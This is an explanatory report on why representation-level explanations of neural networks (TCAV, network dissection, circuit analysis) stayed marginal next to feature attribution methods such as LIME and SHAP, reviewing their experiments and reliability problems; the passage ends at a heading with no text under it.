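# Why explanations of neural networks' internal concepts and representations stayed marginal in explainable AI

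## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining a network's internals?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field and industry effort, prominent from about 2016, to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. These models learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and the most accurate ones are often far too large for anyone to understand by reading them.

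The usual explanation of such a model is a feature attribution ("attribution" for short), which scores how much each input feature, such as a table column, a word or a pixel, contributed to one prediction. A smaller body of work, which this report calls "representation-level explanation", examines what a neural network's activations and weights encode. Both kinds of method existed by 2017. Companies adopted attribution, while representation-level explanation stayed marginal, meaning that deployed systems rarely used it and software tools rarely included it as a default. A method can be marginal in this sense even if researchers regard it highly.

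In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues divided explanations of neural networks in much the same way. Explanations of a network's processing show why a particular input leads to a particular output, and they compared these to a program's execution trace. Explanations of its representation answer "What information does the network contain?", and they compared these to an account of the program's internal data structures. They also listed networks designed from the start to be easier to explain. A large survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), repeated the split between processing and representation and classed LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, as explaining processing.

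The comparison with an execution trace overstates what attribution shows, because a trace lists the steps a program took and an attribution lists no steps. Gilpin and colleagues themselves conceded that some of these methods only draw connections between inputs and outputs and do not represent the underlying decision process.

### From pixels to a score

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made of units (also called neurons) that do simple arithmetic. An image classifier, for example, receives a photograph of a zebra as numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A unit in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's activations, and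 so on up to the last layer, which has one unit for each class, such as "zebra" or "horse", and produces a score for each. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on many labelled photographs.

Suppose a unit late in the network takes its input from three earlier units. Their activations for this photograph are 4, 1 and 3, and the unit's weights on them are 2, −1 and 0.5, so its activation is 8 − 1 + 1.5 = 8.5. The first and third units excite it because their weights are positive, and the second inhibits it because its weight is negative. In image networks, a unit is usually one channel of a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A unit sensitive to stripes would be active along the zebra's flank but not over the grass.

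Anyone who has the model can inspect all of this arithmetic, but there is so much of it that it is hard to understand. Gilpin and colleagues report that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned weights and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image. But all those operations pass through only about 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 channels, so it is more promising to study a layer's representation, which is the pattern of activations by which the layer encodes an input.

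A representation is a list of activations, one number per unit, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. If two units have activations 5 and 10, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the value 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A single unit corresponds to the direction that puts all its weight on that unit. A concept, meaning a property that people can name such as "striped" or "wheel", may correspond to one unit, to a direction across many units, or to neither. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an interpretation as a function from the model's space, whose axes are pixels and activations, to the space people think in, whose axes are concepts.

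### Scoring the inputs

Attribution avoids the translation by explaining predictions in terms of input features. In their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller defined an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision for a given example. They wanted a functional understanding of the model and explicitly set aside its inner workings and internal representations. Their definition therefore excludes descriptions of what a layer encodes.

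LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the original model near that input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) applied it to images by cutting the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method greys out random subsets of the patches, records the model's score for each altered picture, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches remain. Altered pictures closer to the original count for more in the fit. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the original model f near the input, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. The weights of g serve as the explanation. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes in 2016.

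LIME could expose faults that a classifier's accuracy did not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that no list of image patches can explain a model that classifies sepia-toned images as "retro", because the tone is not in any one patch.

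Gradient-based saliency maps are older. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the method is very fast, and a heatmap over the photograph displays the result. Montavon and colleagues pointed out that, for a picture of a car, such a map shows what would make the image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car. Other techniques divide the score itself among the pixels.

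SHAP is the best known of the methods that divide the score among the input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains that if features are added in random order, each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when it is added.

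Suppose a loan model uses two features, income and debt. Its score is 0 when neither feature is known, 20 with income only, 10 with debt only and 50 with both. When a feature is not known, the method fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores, so the 0 stands for the average applicant. The features can be added in two orders, income first or debt first.

| Order of entry | Income adds | Debt adds |
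|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Debt, then income | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 |
| Average | (20 + 40)/2 = 30 | (10 + 30)/2 = 20 |

Income gets 30, debt gets 20, and the two sum to 50. With n features the rule is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. With two features both weights equal one half, which gives back the averages in the table. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive way of scoring features that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction (counting from the baseline), a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The number of sets doubles with each added feature and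 passes a billion at 30, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

Two lenders whose models work differently could give an applicant identical explanations. In the loan example, the two features together are worth 20 points more than the sum of what each is worth alone, and the Shapley rule splits that surplus evenly, so income gets 30 points and debt gets 20. A second lender's model might give 30 for income alone, 20 for debt alone and 50 for both, and the Shapley values would again be 30 and 20. Knowing the debt adds three times as much in the first model once the income is known, but always adds the same amount in the second. The rule divides the 50 points correctly both times, but the division does not determine the mechanism, the internal steps that turned the application into a score. It also does not support advice to the applicant. According to *Shapley Values*,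 a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

### Describing the internals

A heatmap for the zebra photograph might highlight the animal's flank. The same heatmap could come from a network that detects stripes, one that detects horse-shaped bodies, or one that detects strong contrast between black and white. A representation-level explanation would aim to distinguish these cases, and it would have three parts.

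One part of explaining a network's internals is listing the concepts that a layer encodes. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this by matching each unit's activations against images with labelled colours, textures, parts and objects. Another part is finding out whether the output depends on a given concept. Kim and colleagues tested this with a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples. If a small push along the "striped" direction raises the zebra score, the score is sensitive to stripes. The last part is explaining how the weights combine concepts into further ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced circuits, which are small sets of units or directions and the weights between them. One such circuit combines wheel and window detectors into a car detector.

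Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a layer may encode the grass behind a zebra even though later layers give it no weight when they compute the zebra score. In the lecture slides *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Gilpin notes that visual cues such as saliency maps don't explain why the highlighted inputs were important or how the output could be changed. Gilpin also notes that studies of individual units don't explain why a representation is relevant to the output or how the network learned it.

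Concepts need not be input features, which is the biggest difference in what the two kinds of explanation can cover. Li observes in *Detecting Concepts*, another textbook chapter, that a single pixel seldom means much to anyone and that the number of features limits what an attribution can express. Suppose the loan model is a neural network with many more inputs, and one of its middle layers has come to encode whether an applicant is self-employed, although no column records it. An attribution can only divide the points among the columns. A test on the layer's activations could find the concept, but only if someone thought to look for it and had examples of self-employed applicants.

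### Scope and access

Two other distinctions are independent of this one. The first is between local explanations, which concern one prediction, and global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour over a class or as a whole. Kim and colleagues illustrated the difference with two cat pictures and their saliency maps, one of which shows brighter ears. Even together, the maps don't establish how important ears are to the class "cat", and a person who wants to know must go through many pictures one by one. To address the same need, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users a small, varied selection of local explanations.

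Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method such as LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so a bank can use it on a credit model bought from a vendor even if the bank sees only the model's scores. A concept activation vector (CAV), however, requires the activations of a layer.

| Method | Scope | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | One prediction | Inputs and outputs |
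| SHAP | One prediction | Inputs and outputs; faster versions use the model's structure |
| Gradient-based saliency map | One prediction | Gradients |
| Network dissection | The units of a layer | Activations |
| Testing with CAVs | A class | Activations and gradients |
| Circuit analysis | Part of the network | Activations and weights |

Saliency maps are the attributions most easily mistaken for explanations of a network's internals, because computing them requires access to those internals. They are attributions because they give a score for each pixel of one photograph. A global explanation, which covers a whole class rather than one input, can also leave the network's internal representations unexplained. Simonyan and colleagues also used gradients to synthesise an image that maximises the score of a class. For the zebra class, such an image shows what generally raises the network's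 zebra score, but it doesn't identify any unit or circuit that computes the score.

### The order of events, 2016 to 2021

- **February 2016.** Ribeiro and colleagues release LIME.
- **August 2016.** DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, presents its XAI program to prospective bidders, with slides by Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The research begins in 2017.
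- **April 2017.** Bau and colleagues release network dissection.
- **May 2017.** Lundberg and Lee release SHAP.
- **November 2017.** Kim and colleagues release concept activation vectors.
- **March 2020.** Olah and colleagues publish their introduction to circuits.
- **2021.** The DARPA program ends. The circuits work continues with *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues.

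## How do concept activation vectors work, and what did they show?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures whether a trained network's score for a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes for the class "zebra". Kim and colleagues set four goals for the method, and most of them concern ease of use:

- **Accessibility:** the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning.
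- **Customization:** the user can test any concept, including one that the network's developers never considered.
- **Plug-in readiness:** the method works on an existing network without retraining or modification.
- **Global quantification:** a single number describes a whole class.

The alternative was to build networks that are interpretable by design, which Kim and colleagues thought might be too costly for people who already had an accurate model. They wanted practitioners to adopt TCAV, so indifference to practical users does not explain why it stayed marginal. But TCAV is a "plug-in" in a narrower sense than LIME, because it needs the network's activations and gradients.

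### From example images to a score

The user first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images for comparison. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

The method runs all these images through the network and records their activations at one layer, l. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of the concept images from those of the random images. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The CAV, v, is the vector of length one perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the side with the concept images.

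The next step uses photographs of the class under study, here zebras. For each photograph x, the method computes how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move a little way along v. If fₗ(x) stands for the activations at layer l, and hₗ,ₖ for the rest of the network, from layer l up to the score of class k, this directional derivative is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ hₗ,ₖ(fₗ(x) + εv) − hₗ,ₖ(fₗ(x)) ] / ε = ∇hₗ,ₖ(fₗ(x)) · v.

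The gradient ∇hₗ,ₖ lists how sensitive the zebra score is to each activation in the layer. It comes from the same kind of backward pass that produces a saliency map, except that the pass stops at layer l instead of continuing to the pixels. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|,

where Xₖ is the set of images of class k.

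Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Gradient · CAV | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.12 − 0.32 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 + 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score ignores their size, so it would still be 0.6 if the first derivative were 100 or 0.001 instead of 1.0. A concept that raises the zebra score by a negligible amount in every photograph therefore gets a higher TCAV score (1) than one that raises it a great deal in 60% of them (0.6). A high TCAV score means that the concept consistently raises the class score, but not necessarily that the concept is important. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use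 a measure that accounts for magnitude.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if the "concept" images have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean of the resulting scores differed from 0.5. A Bonferroni correction divided the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, so with two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 became 0.025. They discarded CAVs that failed this test.

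Related concepts often have similar CAVs, so the method also lets users train relative CAVs to distinguish them. To isolate stripes from other textures, for example, the user trains the classifier to separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random ones. Many of the published results use relative CAVs.

### Experiments on image networks

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. Many results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This fitted an earlier observation that images synthesised to excite a network's dumbbell unit included an arm.

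Other results pointed to social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the ping-pong ball class was sensitive to a particular race, an association that other researchers had noticed by inspecting examples and that TCAV now quantified. The race signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output. The networks' training labels included neither gender nor race, so reading the labels would not have suggested testing for them. But nobody had an independent measure of how much either network relied on these concepts, so the evidence for TCAV here is mostly that its results were plausible.

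Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with an approximate ground truth. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. They then trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture.

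For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than the caption, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied with the amount of caption noise, and the TCAV scores closely followed that reliance. This is better evidence than the apron result, though it covers a simple choice between two concepts that the experimenters had planted.

They then showed saliency maps from the same networks to 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. In each task, the person looked at four photographs with their maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were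 very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The study is good evidence that these maps misled people about this question. It doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV results. Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores directly with the ground truth, but relied on crowd workers' judgements to compare the saliency maps with it.

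In the medical test, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that grade and a low score to an irrelevant sign. At grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, which may explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV provided no way to do that.

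### Finding concepts automatically, or building them in

TCAV users also have to guess which concepts to test. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may fail to choose the right ones. Their method, ACE, takes 50 images of a class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It runs every segment through the network and groups those with similar activations. After discarding outliers and groups that come from only a few images, it treats each remaining group as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

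The groups made sense to people. In an odd-one-out test, 30 participants identified the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for human-labelled concepts. When participants described a group in one word, about 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

ACE also found concepts that a user might not have thought to try. For basketball, the most important one was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found jerseys in 48. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, which suggests it needed little information about how the parts were arranged.

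ACE can discover only concepts that occupy a patch of an image, so it would not find an abstract property such as "old-fashioned". It sometimes returned near-duplicates as separate concepts, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. A person still has to look at each group of patches and decide what it represents.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, dealt with the doctor's wish by changing the network itself. A concept bottleneck model has a layer with one unit for each concept on a list that experts supply. The first part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the image, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. One way to train it is to minimise

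Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ],

summed over the training examples. L_Y measures the error in the answer y, L_Cⱼ measures the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If the model has wrongly detected a bone spur in an x-ray, a radiologist can set that unit to zero and get a revised prediction.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the best bottleneck models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, although the corrections came from the dataset's labels and not from doctors working with the model. On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for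 the ordinary network.

They also trained linear classifiers to read the clinical concepts out of an ordinary network, as TCAV does. The correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72, compared with 0.84 in the bottleneck models. A network may not encode a concept that experts care about unless it is trained to do so.

Concept bottleneck models require training data with labeled concepts. The owner of an existing network must also train a new one, so these models lack the plug-in readiness that Kim and colleagues wanted. Their units also may not encode what their labels suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) traced the predicted concepts back to the input and reported that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

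### How far can a user trust a TCAV score?

The significance test turned out to be too lenient. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, namely textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. The concept came out as significant in every layer they tried, a false positive rate of 100%. They had no independent proof that the network ignored texture in sharks, so some of these positives may have been real, but the test gave them no way to tell relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues did get some negative results, and reported that the test had removed a spurious link between dots and zebras.

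Part of the problem is that a small deviation from 0.5 can pass the t-test when there are many runs. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their mean is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so a mean of 0.53 passes easily. All 500 runs use the same concept images, so even a meaningless collection of images can shift the scores slightly but consistently to one side of 0.5. Pfau and colleagues found that the t-test underestimates how widely the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

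To fix this, they used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains new vectors on the shuffled data and counts how many score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. They also replaced the derivative with the change in the class score after a fixed-size step along the CAV. Together, these changes reduced the false positive rate to 13% for sharks and 5% for aprons, and to zero after correction for multiple tests. With the permutation test alone, the rate for sharks was still 60%, so the t-test was not the only problem.

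Results can also change with the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes with known class definitions. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although linear classifiers could detect crosses in every layer with more than 93% accuracy.

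Such conflicts occurred in a sizeable minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues devised a measure that equals 1 if all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 if they split evenly. A value of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers disagree with the rest. On Elements, the average was 0.84, but 23% of the values were 0.5 or lower. For a selection of classes in ResNet-50, the average was 0.87, and 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower.

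They also gave a mathematical reason. The vectors v₁ and v₂ in two layers are equivalent only if adding v₁ to the earlier layer's activations always has the effect of adding v₂ to the later layer's. If f is the function that connects the layers, this requires f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input's activations a. They proved that this holds only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. The "striped" vectors in two layers probably capture different aspects of stripes, so a user who tests one layer has not tested the concept in general.

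Entanglement, where a vector for one concept also encodes another, is harder to detect. Kim and colleagues had seen something similar when they used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes and the top three were pinstripes. Nicolson and colleagues showed its effect by training a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" included any striped triangle, regardless of colour. TCAV nevertheless gave "red" a high score for this class, because the "red" vector also partly encoded "triangle". The network itself probably was not relying on colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set.

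The same doubt applies to the apron result. If the photographs that defined "female" differed from the comparison images in clothing or setting as well as gender, the score could partly reflect those differences. Relative CAVs were an early answer to this problem, but they help only if the user knows which related concept to compare with the first and the network encodes the two differently.

The choice of comparison images matters too. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for the signs that dermatologists use. With random comparison images, the classifiers' accuracy was only 50–65%, where 50% is chance. With images that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but then opposites such as regular and irregular blood vessels often had the most similar vectors, probably because they shared a comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded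 that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though many of the scores looked reasonable and agreed across layers.

They recommended precautions for using CAVs, such as computing them in several layers, checking that related concepts are as similar as expected, and treating a high score as possibly due to an entangled concept. They also recommended mapping which regions of the image a CAV depends on, since a vector can encode "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. This advice is sensible, but following it takes time and some knowledge of neural networks, which makes CAVs less accessible than Kim and colleagues intended.

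### Later work on variance and cost

Each run of TCAV draws new random images, so the score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The original method offered little guidance on how many images or runs would be enough. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed mathematically in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random images. They checked the results on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text.

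The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling as N grows. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, and some photographs have derivatives so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips their sign. In the zebra example, each flip would move the score by 0.2. Averaging the score over s independent runs solves the problem, because the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise dividing a fixed supply of random images among many modest runs to get a stable score. One large run is better for getting a stable vector, for instance to steer a model by adding the vector to its activations.

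*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) made repeated runs much faster by dropping the classifier. The method averages the activations of the concept images, subtracts the average over all the images and scales the result to length one. It was on average 46 times, and up to 64 times, faster than the usual classifier. For ResNet-50, the time per CAV fell from 135 seconds to 1.1, so 500 runs would take about nine minutes instead of nearly nineteen hours.

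The vectors were close to the old ones and much more stable. In ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between CAVs from different random sets (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) rose from 0.40 to 0.82. TCAV scores led to similar conclusions with either method. The faster computation made new studies practical, such as tracking when a network learns each concept by computing CAVs after every round of training.

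*α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept images as a random sample too, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau held them fixed. *ConEx* (2026) computes CAVs as a difference of averages, a technique from 2019, and uses them to draw saliency maps of concepts, combining the two kinds of explanation.

By 2026, a user could get a stable TCAV score quickly, but the vector might still not represent the intended concept. On a chest x-ray network, Schmalwasser and colleagues' CAVs for clinical findings were about 72% accurate, almost the same as with the slower methods. Averaging over more runs does not help if the "red" vector also encodes triangles, because every run has the same bias. Schmalwasser and colleagues left this entanglement, and consistency across layers, to future work.

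## What did early studies of neurons and circuits find, and what did they cost?

A TCAV user picks a concept and looks for a direction that matches it. Network dissection and circuit analysis instead start with the network's units and look for what each one responds to. Bau and colleagues automated this search with a large set of labelled images. Olah and colleagues did much of it by hand, for a single network, and then studied the weights between units.

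### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau and colleagues merged several existing image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark which pixels show the concept, for example every pixel of a wheel.

Network dissection runs all these images through the network and records a unit's activation at each position. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed. For each image, it then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and keeps the region above the threshold, which serves as the unit's mask. Finally, it compares the masks with the labelled regions of each concept by a measure called intersection over union:

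IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where M is the mask, L is the labelled region, the bars count pixels, and the sums run over the images with labels of the relevant kind. The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

This threshold is low. Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels, the wheels cover 800, and the two regions share 50. Together they cover 500 + 800 − 50 = 1,250 pixels, so the score is 50/1,250, or 0.04. A unit at the threshold can therefore have 90% of its mask outside the wheels and miss nearly 94% of the wheel pixels. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared, so the choice of 0.04 matters less for comparing networks than for saying what a particular unit detects.

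Many of the comparisons made sense. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the lower layers contained mostly colour and texture detectors, and the last convolutional layer had more detectors for objects and parts. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because one scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input had no colour.

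Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Earlier research had found no difference. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced each with a random mixture of all 256 by rotating the space of activations.

A rotation loses no information. Suppose one unit responds to wheels and another to grass, and their activations for a photograph are 4 and 2. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives two new units with activations (4 + 2)/√2 ≈ 4.24 and (2 − 4)/√2 ≈ −1.41. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify pictures exactly as before, but neither new unit responds to wheels alone or grass alone.

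In AlexNet, the rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with single units, although it did not directly reward this. The result also means that an accurate network need not have interpretable units. Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but left it with significantly fewer detectors. A company that chose its network for accuracy alone could end up with one that was harder to interpret.

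To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images per unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from the method and others from people, but the workers did not know which, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the research.

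| AlexNet layer | Units that people could interpret | Human labels rated descriptive | Method's labels rated descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method did best in the last layer, where 71% of its labels were descriptive, compared with 91% of human labels. These percentages exclude the units that people could not interpret, about a quarter of that layer.

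Some of the errors come from the fixed list of concepts, because the method can only use labels from Broden. Dissection takes little compute, since it needs no training or gradients, only a pass of each image through the network. Most of the effort goes into labelling the dataset. A hospital that wanted to dissect an x-ray classifier would first need experts to mark clinical concepts pixel by pixel on a large collection of x-rays.

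### Does a unit do what its label suggests?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) set two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition, and Freiesleben found even that evidence weak. Bau and colleagues gave no reason for setting the threshold for a match at 0.04, and the best examples they pictured scored about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold, and about three quarters of the concepts matched no unit. Up to 37 units matched a single concept, "airplane".

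The scores are low partly because of the procedure. A mask covers only about 0.5% of the positions in the dataset. If a concept covers 5% of them, a unit whose mask lay entirely inside the concept would still score only about 0.5/5 = 0.1. A low score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a unit that responds to many other things from one that responds only to the clearest cases of the concept.

The more serious gap is the missing test of function. Freiesleben describes a 2018 follow-up in which Zhou, Bau and others removed units from a network. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on individual classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben inferred that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but that is a guess. The effects could also be small because many units carry the same information, in which case the network can lose one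 of them without much damage and still depend on the group.

In 2020, Bau's group published another study, which tests Freiesleben's second condition directly by removing units and measuring how much the network's performance falls. This is only a partial reply, because removing a unit can show that the network needs it to recognise a class, but not that the concept in the unit's label is the reason. Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who discouraged units from specialising in particular classes during training. Accuracy sometimes improved, so a network may not need specialised units to perform well.

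### Reading a network without a list of concepts

Olah's team at the AI company OpenAI wanted to know how units work together. They concentrated on InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, one of the classifiers on which Kim and colleagues had tested TCAV. Their main tool was feature visualization, which creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It usually begins with random noise, x, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation, a(x):

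x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η is a small step size. Simonyan and colleagues had used the same idea to create an image for a whole class.

Feature visualization can settle questions that photographs leave open. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah gave the example of a unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads. The unit might instead be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The image synthesised to activate the unit contained a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as in a head. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the unit seems to detect heads.

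Freiesleben objected that the images vary with the starting noise and the exact objective, and that people tend to see familiar things in strange pictures. Both are good reasons not to rely on a single image. The circuits researchers also looked at the photographs that activated each unit and, for some units, ran much more demanding tests.

Unlike network dissection, feature visualization can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. Olah and colleagues found a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other, and named them high-low frequency detectors. The units puzzled them at first, but this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background, so it is useful for recognising objects.

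They summed up their view of neural networks in three claims, using "feature" for a property that a layer detects rather than for an input feature:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activations. Often the direction is a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

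Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, of which two survived and the third turned out to be badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim, universality. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four kinds of image network, but had not systematically compared whole circuits.

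### The case for curve detectors

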